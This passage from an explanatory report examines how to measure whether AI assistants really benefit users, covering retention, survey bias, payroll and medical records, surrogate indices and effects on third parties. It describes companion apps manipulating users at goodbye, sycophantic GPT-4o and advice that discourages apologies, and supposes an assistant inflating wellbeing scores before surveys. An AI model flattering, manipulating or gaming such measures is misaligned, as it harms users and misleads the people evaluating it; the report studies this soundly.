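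Equal time doesn't prove that the conversations were equally good, however. People who had grown used to agreement might have become less patient, making their conversations with friends worse. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. The reported difference is between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied than they would have been without any AI.

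Researchers can test whether participants' rating standards have shifted by having them rate an invented person's life as well as their own. Suppose the invented person is a woman who sees her friends every week but sometimes finds them distracted. At the start, a participant rates their own social life 6 out of 7 and the woman's 5. Three weeks later, they rate their own 5 and the woman's 4. Her story hasn't changed, so the participant is probably judging more strictly. If they had rated hers 5 both times, a decline in their own social life would be the more likely explanation. The method assumes that people judge themselves and invented people by the same standard, which they may not.

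Finding that a person's standard has changed doesn't settle whether they are worse off. A hedonist would count the lost enjoyment of friends as a loss even if the friends behaved as before. An objective list theorist might say that the friendships, and so that part of the person's life, were still intact, at least until dissatisfaction led the person to see their friends less.

A change in people's standards can also make the assistant look more helpful than it was. If a chatbot keeps telling an isolated man that most people have few close friends, he may come to rate his social life more highly without seeing anyone. His score on the loneliness scale would improve, and the comparison group would make the improvement look like an effect of good help. Carroll and colleagues' first rule has this weakness because it judges what is good by people's standards at each moment.

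### Comfort just before the survey

An assistant can also affect answers by cheering people up before they respond, without changing their standards. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, the extra lift participants got from chatting about hobbies had gone by the follow-up. An app that asks about wellbeing at the end of a conversation will tend to capture this temporary lift, and an assistant that is about to ask could be especially kind beforehand. Reminding people how far they have come could similarly affect their answers about accomplishment.

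Evaluators can reduce this influence by sending surveys from outside the app, at times unrelated to the person's use of the assistant. Zhao and colleagues sent daily surveys asking participants how they felt, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socializing. The questions about socializing leave less room for interpretation than a general question about loneliness, but people can still misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want. Luettgau and colleagues raise the same concern about participants who said they had followed the advice and felt better.

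These precautions would matter much more if developers began training assistants to raise wellbeing scores. Psychologists validated the standard scales on people who were not talking daily with a system built to improve their answers. Evaluators would have to revalidate the scales on users of such an assistant, for instance by comparing the users' answers with reports from friends who don't use it.

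## Retention and usage records of deployed assistants

Retention is the share of users who return to a product after a given time. If 1,000 people try an assistant on a Monday and 300 of them use it the following Monday, its one-week retention is 30%. A developer can calculate this from records its servers already keep, without having to persuade people to answer a survey.

Retention costs almost nothing to measure and is available within days. It covers everyone who tried the product, including people who would never fill in a questionnaire. It also records what users do, which can differ from how they rate the assistant, since a user can press thumbs-up out of politeness and never return. Developers can also randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant (an A/B test) and compare how many return to each.

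The best argument for using retention to measure benefit is that people tend to drop tools that fail them, especially when they can easily switch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users recruited mostly through online technology communities, and 82% of those who gave complete answers used at least two chat services. An assistant that keeps giving these users bad answers should lose them. However, someone may keep using ChatGPT for recipes after taking their legal questions elsewhere, and ChatGPT's retention would not change.

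### Impulses and considered wishes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people can use a product more while getting less from it. They compare this to a party host who sees an empty chip bowl and refills it, although the guest who ate the chips was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Their model concerns feeds of posts or videos, and it assumes that the platform wants to make users happy but sees only their behavior.

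The user in the model has considered wishes and impulses. After each item, there is a probability q that the user still really wants more. Each wanted item is worth v on average, and each item of any kind costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to impulse and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Items consumed after the user has had enough are worth nothing but still cost W. On average, a visit then gives

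items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Moderate pull | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Very strong pull | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
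| Holds genuine interest for longer, no pull | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

A platform that records visits of 14 items can't tell from their length whether users are gaining 1 or 7 units of value. If it keeps strengthening the pull, visits will get longer and longer until people suddenly quit. But a change that strengthens the pull may also make each item more valuable, in which case users can gain up to a point.

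This argument weakens session length as a measure more than it weakens retention, because in the model people decide whether to visit at all according to their considered wishes. A return visit therefore shows that the person expects to gain something, though not how much. This holds only if people can judge what their visits do for them, and the buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping study misjudged that until somebody told them whether their purchase was suitable. The model also leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what people want later.

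### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, can exploit users' impulses when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six such apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers examined the apps' replies, 200 per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used a manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies were manipulative on the sixth app, Flourish, the wellbeing app tested on undergraduates.

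The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a neutral farewell from the chatbot, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. A second experiment found that this reply made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a neutral farewell did. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of users repeated that they were leaving, and many answered out of politeness.

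Retention might correct for this if manipulated users left for good. In a final experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. A reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm raised the average from 46 to 74 out of 100. The "one more thing" reply, which had prolonged conversations most, averaged 43, not significantly different from a neutral reply. Users may therefore quit over crude manipulation but not over the most effective kind. However, these were intentions about an imaginary app, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't track whether anyone actually quit.

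Each user also loses only an extra minute or so, and most conversations contain no goodbye to exploit. Users explicitly said goodbye in about 12% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The experiments give stronger evidence that time in an app can rise without added enjoyment than that the extra time does serious harm.

### The user who gets hired and leaves

An assistant can also score lower on retention because it solves a problem quickly. For example, people may stop using a job-search assistant as soon as they find work, just as they would if they gave up on its advice.

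| Assistant | What happens | Users remaining at week four |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Everyone finds a job after two weeks | 0 |
| Slow | Everyone finds the same kind of job after eight weeks | 100 |
| Useless | Everyone gives up after one week and looks elsewhere | 0 |

Four-week retention ranks the slow assistant first and can't distinguish the fast one from the useless one. If users pay monthly, the slow assistant also earns two payments per user, while the fast one earns only one. Measuring retention later doesn't help, because all three assistants have lost all their users by week nine. The evaluator needs to know why people left, which usage records alone don't show.

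The problem is smaller for help that people need continually, such as programming. A programmer who finishes one task soon has another, so an assistant that works quickly has many chances to be used again. The problem is greatest for help with a single event, such as a divorce or a house purchase.

### What OpenAI measured

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that retention and approval can both fail to reveal the same problem. Before release, OpenAI compared the update with the existing model in an A/B test that measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations generally looked good.

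In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to four employees, people in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI. When the company started tracking them in early 2023, some staff questioned why it mattered whether people used the product.

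Retention was not an independent check on the ratings, because flattery can lead people both to press thumbs-up and to come back. Complaints from users and the company's own testers were more informative, although vocal critics may not have represented users in general. The version that OpenAI restored was also an imperfect baseline, because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

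OpenAI's first explanation of GPT‑4o's sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product often means it worked. It also said that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

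The fast job-search assistant would meet the first of those aims and do badly on the second, at least until its users needed something else. A company can reasonably watch both figures, but it has to decide what to do when they conflict. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Someone who starts using ChatGPT three days a week instead of two adds to that figure whether or not the extra conversation helps them.

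### Wanting without benefit

People can also want to keep using something that they enjoy less and less. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested this with AI in the longer trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with humor, displays of emotion and claims of lived experience. The researchers created them by identifying a pattern in the model's internal activity that produces such behavior, then adding or subtracting set amounts of it. This adjustment is harder for participants to override than a written instruction.

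After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed. Yet people with the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and more intention to seek AI companionship, each by about 6 points. Sadness at parting increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

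After a month, the warm versions had not measurably improved people's emotional or social health compared with the cold versions. The effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (interval from −0.05 to 0.05), and the effect on social health was 0.04 (interval from −0.02 to 0.10). A developer who chose the version people wanted more of would still have picked the warm ones.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant's wanting and liking of the AI changed. Both rose for 45% of people, but 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. Giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one additional case of this pattern. That estimate is fragile, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and individual trends over four weeks are noisy.

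The trial measured wanting mostly through what participants said. The researchers set the daily schedule, so they couldn't see who would have returned unprompted. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm version, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. The results therefore show that attachment and benefit don't always go together, but not how much this raises retention in a real product.

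Moderate warmth also produced the most liking and attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. A company that tuned its assistant for return visits might therefore settle on a version that nobody finds strange. The warm versions made people see the AI as more of a friend. MIT Media Lab reports that people who saw a chatbot as a friend were more likely to experience negative effects from using it, although the finding is correlational.

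### Survivorship

Usage records can also mislead when evaluators combine them with surveys of current users. Among the 139 ChatGPT users who rated it in Awan and colleagues' survey, those who had used it longer were slightly more satisfied, with a rank correlation of 0.18. The researchers suggest that this reflects survivorship, with dissatisfied users having quit before the survey, rather than people growing more satisfied with use.

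Suppose a service starts with equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Each year 90% of the satisfied users stay, but only 50% of the dissatisfied users do. After one year 64% of the remaining users are satisfied, and after two years 76%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can't use a single survey to distinguish this effect from real improvement, such as people learning to ask better questions. They would have to follow everyone who started in the same month, including those who left.

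In the same survey, daily users rated ChatGPT 3.89 out of 5, while less frequent users rated it 3.28. Frequent use may make people appreciate it more, or people who like it may use it more. Nearly 80% of respondents used AI chat daily, so the sample largely missed people who had tried it and lost interest.

Survivorship bias can raise or lower estimates of realized benefit. Suppose that of 100 job seekers using an assistant, 30 find work and leave, 30 give up on the advice and leave, and 40 are still looking. A survey of current users would reach only those 40 and miss both the best and the worst results.

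### Usage records that reveal more

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend measuring both how many people visit and how long they stay. If a change makes visits longer but fewer people come, the product may have become harder to stop using without becoming more useful. Companies can also ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare it with the time they did spend. In the example with very tempting content, the user wanted 10 items and consumed 14. Zero unwanted use would be a poor target by itself, though, because someone who never visits also has none.

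If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably continuing out of momentum. ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions in August 2025. OpenAI could show them to a random selection of users and compare what those users do next with what other users do. It should not treat the button presses as ratings, because the choices are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and someone who just wants to stop may press the second.

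Returning with a new problem is better evidence of benefit than returning with an old one. A person who found work in two weeks and comes back six months later about a rental contract presumably thinks the assistant helped the first time. Someone who asks about the same rejected application for the fifth time may still be waiting for useful advice. Evaluators could have a model sort conversations by problem, as Sharma and colleagues did by risk, but the model would have to read private chats and would sometimes mistake a sensible follow-up for a failure. Evaluators would also need to know who had a new problem to bring. And people may bring new problems because they have become less able to manage alone, a risk that Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments suggest.

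Continued payment is stronger evidence of benefit than a free visit because staying costs the user money. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%.

| Response | Share of paying users |
|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

Someone who would switch evidently thinks a competitor offers better value at the new price, but may still find AI very useful. Only the about 10 people who would stop altogether value paid ChatGPT at less than the new price when the alternative is no AI. The question therefore mixes a comparison with other assistants and a comparison with having no assistant. The answers are also hypothetical, and people often find it easier to say they would cancel than to do it.

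Researchers can measure the value of having an assistant by asking a person for the smallest payment they would accept to give it up for a month. The researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the person's answer, the person receives it and loses access. Otherwise, nothing changes. People do best by answering truthfully, because too low an answer risks losing the assistant for less than it is worth to them, and too high an answer risks missing an offer they would have wanted to take. The $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered people to go without AI assistants doesn't measure this value, because some participants might have accepted much less and people who refused might have wanted much more.

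The price at which people would give up an assistant still reflects what they believe and want. An attached user may demand a large sum to give up a companion that does them no good, and a user misled by an assistant may overvalue its advice. Asking again after a month without the assistant would help detect attachment. If the average answer fell from $60 to $20, habit had probably inflated the first one, although some people may have found a good substitute.

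## Administrative and third-party records

Usage records show what people did with an assistant. Researchers can find out what happened to those people afterward from files that tax offices, hospitals, courts and employers keep for their own purposes. The Bob Emploi trial, which relied partly on such files, found no gain in employment.

### What makes a record independent

A record is a good check on approval if someone other than the developer or the user keeps it, for a purpose unrelated to the assistant, and in the same way for people who never used the assistant. Payroll data usually qualify because employers report wages for tax purposes, and the clerk who files the figures doesn't know which employees used an assistant for career advice. A developer's logs don't qualify, if only because they contain no data on non-users.

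Administrative records rarely show whether a person used AI, so researchers link them to a source that does. They can survey people and match the answers to the records by identity number, match a tool's logs to employees' accounts, or randomly assign the assistant and record who received it. If some users are mislabeled as non-users, the measured effect tends to be too small. Suppose an assistant raises its users' pay by 5%, but 20% of the supposed non-users use it too. Pay in the non-user group then rises by 1% on average, and the comparison shows a gain of only about 4%.

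### Time savings and pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared what Danish workers said about chatbots with official records of their pay. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, to answer a survey, and about 25,000 did. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

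Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 70% of users said they saved time. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had used one, and 19% of users said they saved more than an hour on each day of use.

Users also earned more. Those with encouraging employers earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers didn't encourage chatbots, and other users earned about 4% more. But these gaps already existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes in pay:

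effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting difference between the groups. It assumes that their pay would have changed by the same amount without chatbots, which is more plausible if the groups' pay was changing similarly beforehand. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour had no detectable gain.

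The contrast is large, since an hour is about an eighth of a normal working day. Workers may have overestimated their savings, as METR's programmers did. The savings may also have been real without raising anyone's pay. About 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, so their employers may have received the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Pay records also wouldn't show whether the work had become easier or more pleasant. Users' own answers were consistent with the pay records, as 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

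Occupation was the only recorded outcome that changed. Chatbot users became more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped people enter better-paid work, but people also often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, and newcomers may have turned to chatbots because they had a lot to learn.

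The sample also left out people who had already lost a job in one of the 11 occupations, since everyone in it held such a job in mid-2024. Humlum and Vestergaard partly addressed this by using the official records to follow everyone employed at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. These workers' hours changed similarly whether or not the workplace encouraged chatbots. The results cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and effects on pay could take longer to appear or differ with newer tools.

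### A record that was also a target

Records of the work itself can change sooner than pay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the product). The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

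The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. They attribute a 46% increase to AI at April 2026 levels of use. Estimates of the average effect over the whole period range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

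Developers knew which number mattered, so they had a reason to raise it without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into two. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. The increase in size is weak evidence, though, because AI tools tend to write longer code than people do.

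The company also tracked quality, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, so the drop in review could have kept the reversal rate from rising. By the end, the company was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, which made its count of pull requests much less independent than a tax record, even though no AI developer kept the count. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't show what the extra code was worth.

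### From writing code to reaching users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) followed software closer to the people who might benefit from it. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with internal Microsoft data on who used AI tools. Because many developers use AI privately, they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

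| Recorded activity | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because the release figure excludes agents that work alone, which can't publish releases. The other two generations of AI tools raised commits by about 140%.

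Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool appear to increase output. Demirer and colleagues tested for this using two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the result.

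The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing and testing. They fitted a simple model to the autocomplete results. If output at one stage grows by a factor of x and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the model implies that output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75/x³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code (x = 2) would therefore raise the next stage's output by 43%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 59%, because people could not process the code fast enough. The model is highly simplified, but it explains why an evaluator who counts lines of code may greatly overestimate what AI adds to finished software.

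App stores record what happens after an app is released. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spread of coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores where researchers could measure it, using downloads for the Google and Chrome stores and user ratings for Apple's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

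The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them among so many others. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Three months may also be too short for a good app to build an audience. Store records also miss software that companies write for internal use. Someone who uses AI to build an app for their own small business may benefit considerably even if no one else downloads it.

### Profits that owners reported

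Financial results don't always come from independent records. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. It compared a GPT-4 business mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp with a standard business guide (ICTworks, 2024). The researchers measured revenue and profit by asking the owners to report both for the past week and month, in three surveys before the trial and four after it began.

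The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the mentor, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but put different advice into practice. An expert panel that read only the conversations would probably have missed this difference.

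The owners estimated their profits themselves, so the figures could contain errors that official accounts would not. The comparison would still be fair if both groups made the same kinds of mistakes, but a mentor that taught owners to track their expenses could lower their reported profit without changing their actual profit. Tax records would avoid this problem only for businesses that file accurate returns, and they would miss many informal businesses. Mobile payment records might be a better check, although they would leave out cash.

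### Missed cancers and eviction cases

Medical researchers can often use outcomes that patients don't have to report. The Penda trial counted treatment failures within 14 days, while *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tracked outcomes for up to two years. This Swedish trial tested AI that helps radiologists check mammograms for breast cancer. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists.

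The main outcome was interval cancer, which Gommers and colleagues define as breast cancer that screening did not detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because an interval cancer may be one that the program missed, while a program can find more cancers by detecting slow-growing tumors that would never have caused harm. Swedish doctors must report new cancers to a national register, so the register normally includes interval cancers regardless of how the clinic read the original scan.

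HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. A rough calculation from these counts suggests that the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was not worse by more than an acceptable margin. Even with more than 100,000 women, it had too few cases to show whether AI prevents interval cancers. Deaths from breast cancer would matter more, but they are rarer and take much longer to occur.

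Researchers can also use court files to measure the benefit of legal help. In a study published in 2013, the legal scholar James Greiner and his colleagues worked with tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts court. All the tenants could get limited help, and some, chosen at random, were also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. Researchers could use the same design to test a legal chatbot.

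Court files use broad categories, however. A tenant who agrees to leave in exchange for having a large debt canceled loses the home but may be better off overall. And if a chatbot persuades tenants to move out before the landlord sues, there will be no court file. Researchers should therefore follow everyone who asked for help, including people who never went to court.

### When AI writes the record

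Many American doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and draft the notes. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Insurers pay according to those codes, so a change in how doctors write notes can change how their patients appear in the records.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied 1,565 physicians and reported that the 698 who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more in relative value units, the measure of medical work that American insurers use to set payments. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. Advisory Board (2026) puts the gain at roughly $3,000 a year per physician and describes several possible causes. A scribe can save time that the doctor uses to see more patients, which provides more care. It can also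 raise billing without providing more care, by documenting that a visit was complex enough for a higher code or by suggesting codes that the doctor would have left out.

Trilliant Health, a research company, examined billing by six health systems that had adopted AI scribes and found that visits shifted toward higher codes in all six between 2018 and 2024 (HLTH, 2026). But the American rules for coding office visits also changed in 2021, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much AI contributed. *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, a Healthcare Innovation article that includes comments from Trilliant's chief research officer, Allison Oakes, suggests that the increase may reflect more accurate notes rather than deliberate overbilling.

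Insurers and hospitals disagree about the cause. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* cites an estimate from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company tied to insurers, that aggressive AI-assisted coding added about $2.3 billion to health spending. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an aging population.

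More complete coding can make care look better than it is, even if every new code is correct. Hospitals often compare the number of patients readmitted with the number expected from their recorded illnesses. Suppose a hospital readmits 100 of 1,000 patients and the expected number is also 100, for a ratio of 1. It then adopts a scribe that lists more of each patient's illnesses, which raises the expected number to 120. If 100 patients are still readmitted, the ratio falls to 0.83, and care appears to have improved by 17% although patients are doing no better.

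Evaluators can avoid this by adjusting only for illnesses recorded before clinicians started using the scribe. They can also choose outcomes the scribe doesn't record, such as deaths. Claims data would still be useful for measuring what care costs, since a higher code raises the bill whether or not the patient was sicker.

### Consent, gaps and delay

Linking someone's chatbot conversations to their tax or medical file could reveal a great deal, including things they have told nobody else. Most evaluations can use a list of who had access to the assistant and when, instead of the conversations. A statistics office can match that list to the files and replace names with codes before researchers see the data. The Danish researchers worked with de-identified numbers in this way.

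Researchers who need consent should ask for it before assigning people to groups. If they ask afterward, people who were disappointed with the assistant may refuse more often. Asking first can still leave a sample that differs from the population, but it keeps the groups comparable with each other.

Records also capture little about some people. Using public data, Demirer and colleagues identified only 24% of developers who used autonomous agents, because the rest used them only in private projects. Payroll files omit unpaid work, so a parent who uses an assistant to arrange shorter hours and spend more time with a child appears only as someone whose earnings fell. Evaluators can interpret that drop correctly only if they asked people beforehand what they wanted.

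Official records can also take years to become available. The Swedish trial finished enrolling women in December 2022, and its results on interval cancer came out in January 2026.

### Predicting slow outcomes from early ones

In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early outcomes into a prediction of the slow one to shorten the wait. The method needs data from a trial in which only the early outcomes are available so far, and older records of similar people that contain both the early outcomes and the slow one.

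Let Y be the slow outcome, S the early outcomes, and X what the researchers knew about people at the start. They first use the older records to estimate the average slow outcome for each combination of S and X:

h(S, X) = average Y among people with the same S and X

They then calculate h for everyone in the trial and compare the groups:

estimated effect = average h with help − average h without help

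Suppose researchers want to know how a career assistant affects earnings after five years. In older records, the best prediction of those earnings is $10,000, plus $8,000 if the person had a job after six months, plus half of their first-year earnings. In the trial, 70% of the group with the assistant had a job after six months, and the whole group's first-year earnings averaged $20,000. The comparison group's figures were 65% and $19,000. The average predictions are $25,600 and $24,700, so the estimated benefit is $900 a year.

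Athey and her colleagues applied the method to a job training experiment in California. They found that researchers could have used the first year and a half of data to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) 35% smaller than if they had used all nine years of data. The early estimate can be more precise because it leaves out much of the luck that affects people's lives in later years.

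The main assumption is that the help affects the slow outcome only through the early ones, so two people with the same S and X must have the same expected Y, whether or not they had help. Suppose the career assistant writes users' applications so well that they never learn to write their own. They find work quickly, but after losing a job they take longer than other people to find another. If this lowers their fifth-year earnings by $600, the true benefit is $300, and the index's estimate of $900 is three times too high.

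The index can also understate an assistant's benefit. An assistant that persuades people to train as nurses may reduce their earnings in the first year and raise them in the fifth. If the index used only early jobs and pay, the training would look harmful. Adding enrollment in training to the early outcomes would help, if the older records include it. Using several early outcomes makes the index more likely to cover the important ways an assistant affects later earnings, but researchers have to think of those ways first.

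The link between early jobs and later careers in the older records must also still hold. If AI has changed which early jobs lead to good careers, a formula estimated on people who started work ten years ago may give the wrong answer even when the main assumption holds.

Researchers can test part of this while they wait by using six-month results to predict one-year earnings, then comparing the prediction with actual earnings. A large error would suggest that the assistant affects earnings in ways the index misses, or that the older records no longer apply. A small error would be reassuring about the first year but not the fifth, so they should keep collecting earnings records after they publish the forecast.

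## Studies that measure effects on people other than the user

Most outcome measures cover only the person who gets the help. An assistant's output often reaches other people, though, and the user's ratings, wellbeing and pay don't reflect what happens to them. Suppose a manager saves 20 minutes by having an assistant write a message. It is longer and vaguer than one she would have written herself, so each of its five recipients needs an extra 6 minutes to work out what she wants:

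20 − (5 × 6) = −10 minutes

The manager saved 20 minutes, but the group as a whole, including her, lost 10. A survey of users would reach only the manager, who is pleased. If she sends two such messages, she saves 40 minutes and the group loses 20, so a measure taken only from users can keep rising while the total benefit falls.

### One side of a quarrel

Advice about a personal conflict affects at least one person outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people in the United States. The 2025 preprint covered two of the experiments, with 1,604 people.

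In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's behavior as either justified or unjustified. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They then read a reply that affirmed or criticized the poster's behavior. The table shows the differences, on seven-point scales, between the answers of people who got affirming replies and those of people who got critical ones.

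| Measure | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

The questions about repair asked whether people should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. In the imagined disputes, people also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after critical AI replies, compared with 50% after affirming ones. The affirming replies received higher quality ratings, so a developer choosing by those ratings would have picked the replies that led to fewer apologies.

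The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they can't separate how much affirmation reduced people's willingness to apologize from how much criticism increased it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, the model took its assigned side whatever had happened, so the critical version may have urged some people to apologize for things that weren't their fault. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outside readers had already judged who was wrong.

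Studies of relationship advice often collect no data from the other person in a real conflict. *Tailored to you* had 992 people talk with an AI over five days about topics such as repairing strained relationships, but its five research questions were all about the user, such as how close people felt to the AI.

Researchers could instead recruit pairs, such as couples or housemates, and randomly give one member of each pair an affirming or a critical assistant. A few weeks later, they could privately ask the other member whether the user had apologized and whether the quarrel was over, without revealing which assistant the user had. Both people would have to consent, so the study would miss many of the worst quarrels. The second person's account can also be biased. For example, if someone rightly stops seeing an abusive relative, the relative's disappointment doesn't show that the advice was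 bad.

### Work passed on to colleagues

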